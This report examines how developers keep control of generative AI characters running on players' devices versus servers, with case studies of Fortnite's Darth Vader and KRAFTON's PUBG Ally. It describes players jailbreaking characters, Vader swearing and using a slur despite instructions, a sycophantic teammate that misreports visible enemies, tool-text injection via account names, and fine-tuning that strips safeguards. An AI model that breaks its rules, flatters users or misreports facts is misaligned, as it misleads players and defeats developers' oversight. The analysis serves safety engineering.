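# Controlling generative AI models that ship inside games, toys and apps

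## What a developer loses when the model runs on the customer's device

A generative model is a program that produces new text, speech or images in response to what a user types or says. Most such models run in data centres. When someone uses ChatGPT on a phone, the model runs on computers that its maker, OpenAI, controls, and the phone only sends messages and receives replies over the internet. Some games, toys and apps now include a model that runs on the customer's own phone, computer, console or toy. Engineers call this an on-device model.

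Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its output is roughly what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A company has server-side control if it keeps the weights on its own machines or rents a model from a supplier who does. It can then monitor the model, filter its inputs and outputs, change it or switch it off. A company that ships the weights to its customers gives up part of that control, and how much depends on the design of the product.

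The loss matters because a language model composes its lines during play, so nobody can read them in advance. Writers script a conventional non-player character (NPC), a game character controlled by software, and testers check the script before the game goes on sale. Some of a language model's faults will surface only after the sale, and how long they last depends on what the developer can still do.

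### One spoken request

Suppose a player asks a blacksmith in a fantasy game where to find a sword. In a guide to its software for running models inside games, the chip maker NVIDIA breaks such an exchange into four steps. Speech recognition turns the player's voice into text. A language model small enough for consumer hardware writes a reply. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio, and an animation program moves the character's lips to match. None of this needs a very large machine. The plugins NVIDIA released in June 2026 for Unreal Engine, a widely used toolkit for building games, combine a language model of 4 billion parameters, or weights, with much smaller models for speech recognition and synthesis.

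Developers have three common ways to keep the blacksmith's answers decent. The simplest is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the player says anything. In NVIDIA's sample code, it is a single line in the game's program: "You are a helpful NPC named TJ in a fantasy game." A studio would add rules about tone and forbidden subjects.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It takes place in the later stages of training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The developer first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights rather than stored in a separate file, so every copy of the weights includes it.

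A guardrail is a check outside the model, such as a word list or a second, smaller model, that blocks unsafe requests before they reach the language model, or unsafe replies before the character speaks them. NVIDIA's original character suite included one, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches ACE for Games with Generative AI*. The 2026 Unreal plugins handle listening, writing and speaking, but a studio that wants a guardrail has to add its own. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on characters and similar agents driven by language models. Only two of the papers built a working guardrail, while 37 relied on a persona or role in the system prompt, which is easy to write but also easy for a determined player to get around. These were mostly research prototypes, and the review left out industry reports, so commercial practice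 may be better.

The parts can sit in different places.

| Part | Server-run product | Fully local product | Mixed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Server | Device | Usually device |
| System prompt | Server | Product's files | Product's files, or fetched from a server |
| Language model | Server, with its refusal training | Device, with its refusal training | Either |
| Guardrail, if any | Server | Device | Either or both |
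| Speech synthesis | Server | Device | Either |

Fully local systems already exist outside the big studios. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes a voice assistant that listens, writes and speaks without an internet connection. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) describes an offline system for NPC text dialogue, with a small model trained for each persona.

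When a product runs some AI models on the customer's device and others in the cloud, the developer's control depends on how the work is divided. TechPowerUp (2024) reported that in a 2024 demonstration of the robot-combat game *Mecha BREAK*, speech recognition and the language model ran on the player's machine, while ElevenLabs supplied the character's voice from the cloud. A voice service has to receive the text of a reply to speak it, so a filter could still run at that one point outside the player's machine. Firebase (2026), Google's app-building service, announced an experimental Android mode in which an app uses the phone's own model if it has one and a cloud model if it does not. The developer may therefore have quite different degrees of control over the same app on different phones.

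### Why developers run the model locally

Speed is the reason that game developers give most readily. In the studies that Mian and colleagues reviewed, replies from large cloud models took between 2.6 and 15 seconds, against the one second or less that game designers usually aim for. Those timings come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old models by now, and a turn-based mystery tolerates delay that a shooter does not. But developers of a current game had the same trouble. KRAFTON, the studio behind PUBG Ally, a talking computer-controlled teammate, told NVIDIA in a 2026 interview that cloud models often answered too slowly for players under fire, since the network's delay came on top of the model's. (NVIDIA sells the graphics cards on which local models run, and is hardly neutral here.)

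Mian and colleagues point out that a million daily players, each exchanging 50 lines with game characters, would generate 50 million paid requests a day. None of the papers they reviewed estimated the cost. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a comparison of local and cloud assistants, lists $0.009 per query for Anthropic's large model Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, 50 million requests would cost $450,000 a day. A studio would choose a cheaper model and send shorter requests, so the real cost should be far lower, but it would still grow with every hour of play, while the player may have paid for the game only once.

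*OpenJarvis* found that a local model cut fees per query about 800-fold and delay about fourfold, but lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. However, the local model behind the fee and accuracy figures has 122 billion parameters, far too many for a phone or a toy. The 800-fold saving also leaves out hardware and electricity, which the player would pay for in a game.

Privacy and offline use are the last arguments for running the model on the device. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* promises app developers that user input and model output stay on the device, that features work without a reliable connection, and that calls add no server cost. This is a serious benefit for a diary app or a child's toy, because a conversation that never leaves the device cannot leak from a company's server.

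A developer whose model runs on the customer's device has to use a smaller model. Quantization partly eases this limit by storing each weight at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits into less memory, and when done carefully it reduces quality only a little. Apple (2025) compressed the model built into its phones and computers, which has about 3 billion parameters, to 2 bits per weight. This cut the memory needed for the weights from about 6 gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits to about 0.75 gigabytes, or slightly more because Apple kept one component at 4 bits. After some further training to recover lost quality, the compressed model scored about 4.6% worse on a test of mathematics in several languages and 1.5% better on a test of general knowledge.

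Choosing a model with few parameters to begin with lowers quality more. One prototype in the review by Mian and colleagues, a mystery game called *Killer on Board*, ran a 3-billion-parameter model locally, and its developers judged it too weak to give the characters distinct personalities. Fourteen of the 42 papers used smaller models for speed or economy, but none measured the loss in quality. A guardrail model would also have to share the device's memory with the language model and the game's graphics, so a studio has a practical reason to leave it out.

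### Five powers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it without users having to install anything, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI says its staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

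Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. It is open-weight, meaning that OpenAI has published its weights for anyone to download. People download it more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it would have had no reliable way to stop people from using the copies they had already downloaded.

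*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do with a model, from limiting the rate of use to discontinuing it, and argues that developers who openly release powerful models lose all of these controls over each downloaded copy. For a consumer product, the five controls that matter most are seeing conversations, filtering them, changing the model, banning a user and switching the feature off. The developer does not lose all five at once.

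The developer first loses the ability to see how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that once people have downloaded a model, there is no central point from which the developer can monitor its use. The developer can ask users to report bad answers, as Apple does with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on generated images, but will learn only of the failures that users report. Uploading the conversations would let the developer see them, but would sacrifice the privacy that helped to justify running the model locally.

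The developer can still filter content on the device, but the filtering is weaker because the developer cannot study what the guardrail blocks and tighten it the same day. The guardrail does work without a connection, and for most customers it may work as well as one on a server.

How much control a developer keeps over the model depends on who delivers the updates. When the model runs on a server, a developer who uses Firebase can rewrite the system prompt, swap the model or adjust the safety settings from a web page, and the changes reach every copy of the app at once. A studio that packs its own model into a game has to release a new version and wait for players to install it. On Android, a system service runs the phone's shared model and keeps it up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano* page. This saves the app's developer work, but the developer has to rely on Google to correct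 a fault in the model.

Banning a user and switching off the feature both depend on the customer wanting to stay connected. A multiplayer game can ban an abusive player from its matches, which also cuts off access to an AI teammate that exists only in matches, wherever the model runs. The maker of a single-player game has no equivalent way to enforce a ban. Any product can check a setting on the developer's server each time it starts, and keep the character silent if the developer has withdrawn it. But the developer must decide in advance what happens when the product can't reach the server. If the character stays silent, the product no longer works offline, but if it talks, anyone can get around the shutdown by disconnecting from the network.

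### Four users

How well a safety measure holds therefore depends on who has the product. The measures fail in a different order in each of four situations.

An ordinary online user plays the game as sold and accepts updates, so every measure in the product works and corrections arrive after some delay. Such a user can still do harm. Mian and colleagues report that players of *Vaudeville*, a detective game with model-driven characters, devised jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) and shared them with one another. A developer can block a popular jailbreak within hours if the model runs on a server, but with a local model the jailbreak keeps working on each device until the update reaches it.

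An offline user may have no bad intentions. Some people lack a connection or never update. *Exploring Mobile App Updates* (University of Arizona, 2024) summarises a study of millions of Android users, which found that some update within a day, some keep an old version although newer ones exist, and some install the new version and then go back. The offline user keeps the system prompt, guardrail and refusal training that shipped with the product. These still protect as well as they did on the day of sale, with the same faults.

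Someone who edits the product's files can remove more of the developer's controls. The system prompt may be a line of text on the disk, and Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable filters that sit outside it. The refusal training remains because editing these files does not change the model's weights. The developer also keeps control of any online service attached to the product. Firebase, for instance, can check that a request to a cloud model comes from an untampered copy of the app, but a local model will run without that check.

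Anyone who holds the model's weights can train them further, which is called fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences can at best make the job laborious. A model cannot easily reveal what it never learned, so removing harmful topics from the original training data might still help. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as more robust than defences that fine-tuning can reverse. However, the evidence is mixed and not very reassuring for games. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but does not last for simple tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A toymaker worries mostly about insults, sexual talk and bad advice, which are tendencies of this kind.

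| Measure | Online user | Offline user | File editor | Retrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Works | Works as shipped | Removable | Removable |
| Guardrail on the device | Works | Works as shipped | Removable | Removable |
| Refusal training | Works | Works as shipped | Works | Removable |
| Updates and remote switch | Work after a delay | Do not arrive | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Works | Works | Works | Partly lasts |
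| Ban from online services | Works | No effect offline | Works | Works |

"Works" here means only that the measure is still in place; a jailbreak may defeat it all the same.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip a model's safeguards, which must be true of most people who buy a talking toy. But one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with many others. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and downloading one takes no skill. Still, someone who looks for an uncensored character has made a choice that a child with an unmodified toy has not, so a developer can reasonably put the child first.

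### What delay costs: a hypothetical calculation

When the user is online, the main loss is time. A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much this matters. Suppose one million players each make 20 exchanges a day, and 1 exchange in 100,000 goes badly wrong. That gives 20 million exchanges and 200 serious failures a day. Suppose also that the developer discovers the fault and has a complete fix ready one hour later.

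On a server the fix reaches everyone at once. The fault lasts one twenty-fourth of a day and produces about 8 more failures.

In a local product the fix is an update that players must install. Let half of the remaining devices install it every seven days, in a steady trickle, so that half run the old version after a week, a quarter after two weeks, and so on. Write *U* for the number of players, *e* for exchanges per player per day, *p* for the chance of a failure, *d* for the days needed to prepare the fix, and *h* for the days in which half of the remaining devices update. The number of failures after discovery is then

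*N* = *U* × *e* × *p* × (*d* + *h* / ln 2)

where ln 2, about 0.693, comes from adding up the shrinking share of old devices over all future time. With *h* at 7 days the result is about 2,000 failures, some 240 times as many as on the server. For a server-run product *h* is zero and only the first term remains.

The formula assumes that players who update late play as much as the others, that the failure rate stays constant, that the fix works, and that everyone eventually installs it. The last assumption is the weakest. *Who's left behind?* (Rula, Richter and colleagues, 2020) tracked updates to some 35,000 applications between 2016 and 2020, using logs from a large content delivery network. The seven-day figure fits the start of its curves well. On the PlayStation 4, iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers, 80% of applications had at least half their use on the new version or a later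 one within 8 days. After that, real users update much more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula has 90% of devices up to date in 23 days, but half of the versions that ever reached 90% took 145 days or more.

One release of the Chrome browser on Android that they tracked reached 50% after 8 days, 75% after about 81 and 90% after 423. Straight lines between those points, which somewhat overstate the lag, turn the hypothetical 2,000 failures into about 18,600 over fourteen months, with 20 a day still to come. (Rula and colleagues counted requests to servers, so their percentages only approximate shares of devices, and devices that never connect do not appear at all.)

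Updates seem to reach fewer machines where no app store pushes them. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) spent a year scanning the internet for machines that ran Ollama, a program for hosting one's own language model, and had left it open to strangers. For each of five known security flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses were upgraded in place. Most of these machines were probably rented servers, and many addresses disappeared within days, so the figures are little direct evidence about toys or phones. They do suggest that few owners update when nothing prompts them to.

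On consoles, by contrast, updates can spread quickly. On the PlayStation 4, 65% of applications reached 90% adoption within a day. Rula and colleagues attribute this to downloads during idle hours and, above all, to online games that won't run on an old version. A studio with a local model can set the same requirement. It can also keep the system prompt and an off switch in a small file that the game fetches at each launch. That would prevent most of the 2,000 failures for online players but wouldn't help offline ones. If 5% of the million players never connect, they alone account for 10 failures a day, or 3,650 a year.

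This calculation counts only the failures that occur after the developer discovers the fault. OpenAI needed a weekend to recognise a problem that it could observe across all of ChatGPT. A developer who cannot see conversations has less to work with. If players reported one bad answer in a hundred, the developer would hear of two of the 200 failures each day, and another 200 would occur every day it spent working out what the reported cases had in common.

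## Fortnite's Darth Vader: an AI character controlled from the server

On Friday 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a conversational Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite*. Players who defeated him in a match could recruit him to their squad and talk to him through a microphone by pressing a button. The models behind him ran on servers, so Epic kept the control that the maker of an offline character gives up, and it needed that control within hours of his release.

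According to Epic Games' announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated Vader's replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech in a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who voiced Vader in the Star Wars films, died in 2024. His family approved the project.

### Two failures and two fixes

According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7:00 a.m. US Eastern time. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which Vader repeated a streamer's swear word while scolding her for vulgarity. About 40 minutes later another player posted a clip in which Vader used a homophobic slur. At 11:19 Epic announced that it had corrected the swearing with a hotfix, a small change made between regular updates.

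The correction probably came well before the announcement. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Epic said it had acted "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game". Taken literally, that puts the hotfix at 9:00 or earlier, since the clip was already circulating at 8:30. But the half-hour is Epic's own figure. From the times they could observe, outsiders could confirm only that the correction came within the little under three hours between the clip and the announcement.

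Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, published the same day, reported that Fortnite's official account had replied to the clip of the slur, saying Epic had changed the character's response there too. Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* described Epic fixing each slip quickly while players kept finding new ones. Kotaku also reported that players found ways around the block on expletives.

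Epic told Game File that its team had written system instructions and filters to stop replies that broke the game's rules or might harm players. People who search the game's files for hidden material found part of the instructions, which ruled out romance, politics, gambling and child exploitation, among other subjects. One of them reported a rule that Vader should "never say or repeat any offensive word". If that text is authentic, the model broke a plain instruction within an hour and a half of its release. Checking the model's replies against a simple list of banned words before they were voiced would have caught the swearing, so Epic's filters either lacked such a list or applied it badly.

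Other embarrassing replies contained no forbidden words. Game File describes Vader telling a player that the Force is a more potent ally than a Jeep Wrangler, while standing near an officially licensed Jeep. When asked about Spanish, he called it a useful tongue for smugglers. A filter would have to judge meaning to stop replies like these, and it would then also block some of the harmless jokes that presumably made people want to talk to him.

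### What the clips can prove

GamesRadar+ cautioned that it was unclear how players had produced the slur, or whether somebody had edited the clip. Epic's reply makes editing unlikely. Epic had a Disney licence to protect, so it had a strong reason to say if the clip was fake, but it announced a correction instead. The two clips and Epic's responses are therefore good evidence that both failures happened.

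The clips are almost no evidence of how often Vader misbehaved. Nobody outside Epic knows how many conversations players had with him that morning. If there were a million, the clips would be consistent with two failures or with 20,000 that mostly went unrecorded. The sample is also badly skewed, because many players were trying to make him misbehave, and people post the attempts that work and not the ones that fail. The failure rate among people trying to break a character may be many times the rate among players who want advice about the next fight, and a parent would mostly want to know the rate for players who want advice.

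Failures could have been rare even though the first one came quickly. Suppose a character goes wrong once in 100,000 exchanges. A studio that tests it with 10,000 exchanges before release has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.905). A million exchanges with the public would then produce about ten failures on average, possibly within hours. A very popular game will expose rare faults on its first day, whichever computer the model runs on.

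A lack of new clips after the fix would also be weak support for Epic's statement that the swearing "shouldn't happen again", because people lose interest in a joke. Better evidence would come from a tester who chooses a set of attempts in advance, runs them before and after the correction, and counts the failures. Even if 300 independent attempts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the test.

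### How Epic could correct the character so quickly

Epic did not say what the hotfixes changed. It could have rewritten the instructions, added to its filters, or tightened the safety settings that Google offers with Gemini. All of these changes can be made on the server without changing the model's weights. Some of the instructions had evidently reached players' machines, since people found them in the game's files. Players could read them there, but couldn't change the instructions the model received as long as the server ignored edited copies.

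The game also reached the language model through an interface, so the player's machine worked the same way whichever model produced the reply. Epic later replaced the model in a related product, a tool that lets outside creators make talking characters. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) named Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the tool's language model, but the company's current guide, *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, describes models that Epic hosts itself. The change made Epic less dependent on a supplier, because Epic could add instructions and filters to Gemini but only Google could retrain it.

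Besides controlling the model, Epic could use player accounts to limit who talked to Vader. Epic told Game File that Vader would leave the squad of anyone who repeatedly tried to make him break his rules, and that the player could not recruit him again in that session. The feature was off for children until a parent or guardian agreed. Players could also report bad replies from inside the game.

### The same character offline

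Suppose Epic had instead sold Vader as part of an offline game. It would have needed a different language model, since Google does not publish Gemini Flash's weights, but suppose that model made the same two mistakes.

If Vader had run offline, Epic would have heard about the problems just as fast, because streamers would still have posted public clips of him swearing. Epic could have written a correction just as quickly, but delivering it would have taken longer because of the update delay already described. The slur would have made this harder, since it required a second correction the same day. A studio can hardly ask its customers to install two updates in a day, let alone one for every new trick. Epic would have had to hold back the fix for the swearing or leave the slur for the next update.

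The rule that made Vader leave abusive players would mostly still have worked on the player's machine, because a program there can count violations as well as a server can and the penalty lasted only one session. A setting that keeps the character silent for children could also work offline, but the parent's consent would have to be stored on the device, where a determined teenager might change it.

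The voice is a harder problem. Jones's family agreed to its use in Fortnite, and as long as the voice model stays on a server, Epic and ElevenLabs control what it is used to say. An offline Vader would have put the model's weights on millions of machines. Anyone who extracted them could have made the voice read any text, and no update could have stopped them. Keeping the model on a server holds the licensed copy, presumably the best one, to the terms the family accepted, although people can still copy the voice from film recordings.

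Several of these losses result more from the missing connection than from where the model runs. Fortnite needs an internet connection, so Epic could have run a small model on each player's machine and still required it to have the latest instructions before every match. The maker of PUBG Ally could do the same.

### Rules for characters that other people write

Fortnite also hosts games, called islands, that outside creators build. Epic announced in 2025 that it would give these creators the technology behind Vader, and they got an experimental version in April 2026. They could publish islands with talking characters from 30 July, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). A creator describes a character's personality and knowledge in ordinary language and picks a voice, so Epic is now accountable for characters it did not write.

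Epic Games' main response is a short rule in its *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026). Creators may not design a character to give medical or mental health guidance, or to play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. They may not try to get around Epic's safety systems, and the character must suit the island's age rating. The general rules also apply, which allow occasional mild profanity but prohibit hateful language, sexual expletives and references to alcohol or illegal drugs. A creator who breaks the rules can lose their account.

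The rule on conversations covers personas, prompts and character designs, all of which exist before anyone plays. A reviewer can therefore read a prompt that sets up a virtual girlfriend before the model generates any replies, which makes the rule easier to enforce than one about what characters say. To control the replies, Epic adds its own safety layers to whatever the creator has written. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, for example, the character is supposed to direct them to professional help.

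Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* lists 17 of the company's own characters whose personalities creators cannot edit. The model's memory of a conversation clears after each round. Players who gradually wear down a character's defences, as Kotaku described them doing with Vader, then have to start again, which should make this harder. A local model could also clear its memory each round, without any server.

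Although the models run on its own servers, Epic has chosen not to keep most of what passes through them. It promises in its guide that it does not store players' audio, and that it receives a text log of a conversation only when a player reports the character. It does give creators figures on how players use the feature. To find bad replies, however, Epic depends on complaints, much like a developer whose model runs on the customer's device. It can still filter every reply as it passes through the servers, and it can respond to a complaint with a change that applies to all players.

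A developer with a local model could copy the reporting system too. Fortnite does something similar for voice chat between players. Epic Games' *More Details on How We Built Voice Reporting* explains that the player's device holds roughly the last five minutes of conversation in memory and uploads them only if someone files a report. A talking toy or an offline game could keep its last few exchanges and send them, with the owner's agreement, the next time it went online. The developer would then see the exact words that caused the problem, with a small loss of privacy. The developer would have to allow for forged logs, since a customer who can edit the product's files can probably edit the logs as well.

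Epic's tool lets creators connect a character's answers to events in the game, which raises a problem that Vader did not. In Epic's example, a player who has reached a certain level must persuade a character that they are worthy of a tournament, and the city gates open if they succeed. A player who manipulates that character gets something of value, whereas players who manipulated Vader got only a funny clip. Players of *Where Winds Meet*, another game with AI characters, reportedly talked their way to rewards, which would be the same kind of failure.

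A creator can limit the damage by letting the model decide less. If ordinary program code checks the player's level and caps the reward, a player who persuades the model still gets only what the code allows. The check takes almost no computing power, and it would work as well in an offline game as it does in Fortnite, until someone edits the game's files.

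## PUBG Ally: a talking teammate that runs on the player's graphics card

From 17 June to 1 July 2026, the South Korean company KRAFTON let PC players of its online shooter *PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS* team up with Ella, an AI character they could talk to. The company calls the system PUBG Ally. Ella's models ran on the player's own graphics card, unlike the models behind Fortnite's Darth Vader, which ran on servers. KRAFTON (2025) had announced that the character "operates entirely on-device".

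Ella appeared only in a beta mode, Ally Duo. According to PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026), each match held up to 64 participants, a mix of people, their Ellas and conventional computer-controlled fighters. The mode required an NVIDIA RTX graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. The game disabled the Play button for players without an RTX card.

Those 8 gigabytes had to hold the game's graphics as well as three AI models. The language model, a version of NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, has 2 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would take 4 gigabytes, half the memory on the smallest card allowed, so KRAFTON quantized it. The company did not give the precision, but at 4 bits per weight, for example, the model would need about 1 gigabyte.

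### From the player's voice to Ella's next move

Suppose a player is short of ammunition and wants to know whether it is safe to look for some. The player holds down a key, asks Ella, and releases it. A speech recognition model turns the question into text and passes it to the language model.

The language model gets information about the match by calling tools, small functions in the game that each return a few facts in plain words. It does not receive images of the screen. One tool covers Ella's condition, and others cover her partner, nearby items and the fighting. In an example that KRAFTON's developers gave NVIDIA, a tool returns the sentence "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine."

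The model then writes a reply, an instruction for the game, or both. A speech synthesis model that KRAFTON built reads the reply aloud. The instruction goes to a behaviour tree, a conventional program that chooses a character's actions by checking a fixed set of conditions. The tree handles walking, aiming and shooting. If an enemy opens fire while Ella is on her way to the ammunition, the tree can react without waiting for the language model.

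Events in the match can also trigger the model, so Ella sometimes speaks first. To save time, KRAFTON changes the model's standing instructions as little as possible from turn to turn. The computer can then reuse its earlier calculations on that text and process only what is new.

### Which limits hold when the model misbehaves

KRAFTON's developers limited Ella in several ways, and they told NVIDIA that most of these limits were meant to improve speed and accuracy. Their value for safety is an inference from the design. One way to test this is to suppose that a fault or a jailbreak makes the language model produce the worst text it can. Limits enforced by ordinary game code would still hold, but any that depend on the model's usual behavior would already have failed.

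| Design choice | What it limits | If the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| One map and one mode | What Ella can do | She still appears nowhere else in the game |
| Fixed list of items | What she can do, and what she tends to say | She may promise an item but cannot use it |
| Facts fetched from the game | What the model can know, and what it tends to say | It can ignore or misreport the facts |
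| Habits learned from a larger model | What she tends to say | No protection |
| Behaviour tree | What she can do | She can still take only the actions in the tree |

The behaviour tree is the strongest of these limits. A player might get the model to agree to anything, but the ally can only carry out actions that have a branch in the tree, such as fetching a rifle or reviving a teammate. It can't spend the player's money because the tree has no branch for that. The tree doesn't block offensive speech, because replies go to the speech synthesiser by a separate path.

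The tree can also have faults. AllThings.How's *PUBG Ally Duo*, a guide to the beta, describes Ella standing by without firing while an enemy shot at point-blank range. The tree controls immediate reactions in combat, so the fault was probably in the tree or the information it received, and a safer language model would not have helped.

Ella played in only one mode on one map, Sanhok, which kept her out of ranked matches, where a teammate's mistakes would hurt a player's ranking. The mode also switched off voice chat with other players, so strangers could not use it to talk to somebody else's Ella. Neither restriction limited what players could talk to Ella about, so they could still ask her about an election.

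KRAFTON divided the game's items into those that Ella can use, those that she recognises but cannot use, and those that do not exist in the mode. Training with such a list teaches the model not to promise a weapon it cannot use. KRAFTON has not said whether the game's code also enforces the list. The code hardly needs to, because Ella can use an item only if the game has an action for it.

The tools limit what information about the match reaches the model. This matters in a competitive game, because a tool that returned the positions of hidden opponents would let the player cheat. But the tools cannot ensure that the model reports their results accurately. KRAFTON stated in the system prompt that the tools were the only source of truth about the match, and trained the model to call them again instead of relying on earlier results. These measures encourage the model to check but do not guarantee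 that it will. AllThings.How describes Ella insisting that no enemies were in sight when several were visible, and reporting that a crate of supplies had gone when it was still there. The model may have skipped the check, or the tool may have returned incomplete facts. A player cannot tell which, and KRAFTON could find out only if the game recorded the exchange and sent it back.

Tools that return text may also expose the model to attack. If a tool returned players' account names, an opponent could choose a name that reads like an instruction to the model. KRAFTON has not said whether any of the tools return names.

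Ella learned most of its good behavior from a larger model. KRAFTON gave that model a system prompt containing a fixed description of the game, including Sanhok's landmarks, the weapons and what Ella can do. The larger model then produced sample responses, some of which showed when to look something up in a dictionary of weapons and rules. KRAFTON trained the small model to imitate these samples, a technique called distillation.

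Like refusal training, distillation puts habits in the model's weights, so editing the game's files does not remove them. To change a habit, KRAFTON also has to retrain the model and send out new weights, which causes delays. The beta arrived with Update 42.1, but according to PUBG's notes, Ella's knowledge stopped before Update 41.1, so she might not know about recent equipment such as the Tilted Grip. The dictionary could in principle have filled this gap without retraining, but evidently it did not fill all of it. Not knowing about a new grip is harmless, but a safety correction that required retraining would be slow for the same reason.

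The habits may also differ between languages. Ella spoke English, Korean and Chinese. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that KRAFTON used A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, to train the Korean version. If KRAFTON used different large models to train the other versions, the small models may inherit different lapses, and KRAFTON would have to test a correction in each language.

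AllThings.How also reports that Ella refused to talk about anything outside the match and kept describing herself as a walking PUBG encyclopedia. The guide complains that this made her dull company, but it may be the most useful safety limit on her speech, since it rules out medical advice, politics and romance. It is only a tendency, though, and a determined player might get her to discuss other subjects. How well safety training holds up in small models also matters for many apps outside games.

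### What 40,000 matches can show

Inven Global reports that before the beta, KRAFTON rented entire internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally. The company kept replacing the model with improved versions during the tests. It first scored the versions with a formula that combined several measures of dialogue and action, but the testers ranked them quite differently, so KRAFTON adjusted the formula to fit what players valued.

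The developers told NVIDIA that they also ran automated checks on whether the model used its tools properly and whether its words matched its actions. They ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different players, and compared the players' reactions through surveys and written comments.

Most of this testing, which was extensive for a game character, measured whether Ella was a good teammate. Even if one unchanging version had played all 40,000 matches without using a slur, the true rate of matches with a slur could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a public beta with 100,000 matches a day would have seven or eight matches with a slur each day.

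KRAFTON's evidence is weaker than that, because the company changed the model throughout and hasn't published a count of offensive replies. Recruits who know the developer is studying them are also less likely to provoke a character than strangers playing at home.

Surveys also cannot reveal a fault that players enjoy. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) found Ella "borderline sycophantic" in a demonstration video. One video is weak evidence about the beta, but a studio that tunes a character on what players like may end up rewarding flattery, and would need a separate test to notice.

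### What KRAFTON published about offensive replies

KRAFTON's *Safe and Responsible AI, Ally* (2026), a short statement linked from PUBG's notes, sets out how the company wanted Ella to behave. KRAFTON trained her to stay neutral on politics and religion, to reject hatred, and to refuse explicit sexual content and requests for help with real violence or crime. If a player seems at risk of self-harm, she should direct them to professional help. People inside and outside the company tested her in many situations, but KRAFTON admits that she may still occasionally break the guidelines.

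KRAFTON therefore relies heavily on training. It also mentions "real-time safeguards" that help keep inappropriate content from reaching the player, which suggests some kind of guardrail. KRAFTON does not say what these safeguards check, how often they block a harmless reply, or whether they run on the player's computer. A check on a server would add some of the delay that KRAFTON ran the model locally to avoid, so a light check on the device, such as a word list, seems more likely.

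A word list for a shooter would have to be unusually permissive, because "kill him" is a normal thing to say to a teammate and a filter that blocked it would produce false positives in every match. KRAFTON trained Ella to interpret such language as part of the game first. This is sensible, but it makes Ella more likely to miss real distress, because a distressed player may use the same words as one who is about to lose a fight. A person would listen to the tone of voice, but Ella's language model receives only a transcript.

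*크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (곽, 2026) reports that KRAFTON next plans a model that takes in sound and images together. Such a model might do better because it could in principle use the tone as well as the words, though KRAFTON has not presented the plan as a safety measure.

Neither the safety statement nor the patch notes describe a way to report something Ella said. KRAFTON says it learns from feedback, but a general feedback form is much less useful than a button that sends the last few exchanges. PUBG also turned off replays and spectating in the mode, so a player with a complaint would probably have needed their own recording.

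KRAFTON does not appear to have published any results on offensive speech from the beta either, such as how many complaints it received or how many replies the safeguards blocked. 곽 reports that KRAFTON's head of research on AI for games spoke at a seminar two weeks after the beta ended, about making Ella feel like a person players would want as a partner. AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) announced a talk for 10 November in which Hyunseung Kim, the project's research lead, would share lessons from the live deployment.

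The AllThings.How guide mentions no slurs, which is only mildly reassuring, since a single guide is a very small sample.

### Consent, learning and memory

Players had to accept terms of service after clicking Play. Inven Global describes a separate notice for Ally and reports KRAFTON's assurance that the character is only an in-game helper and does not learn or evolve by itself in real time.

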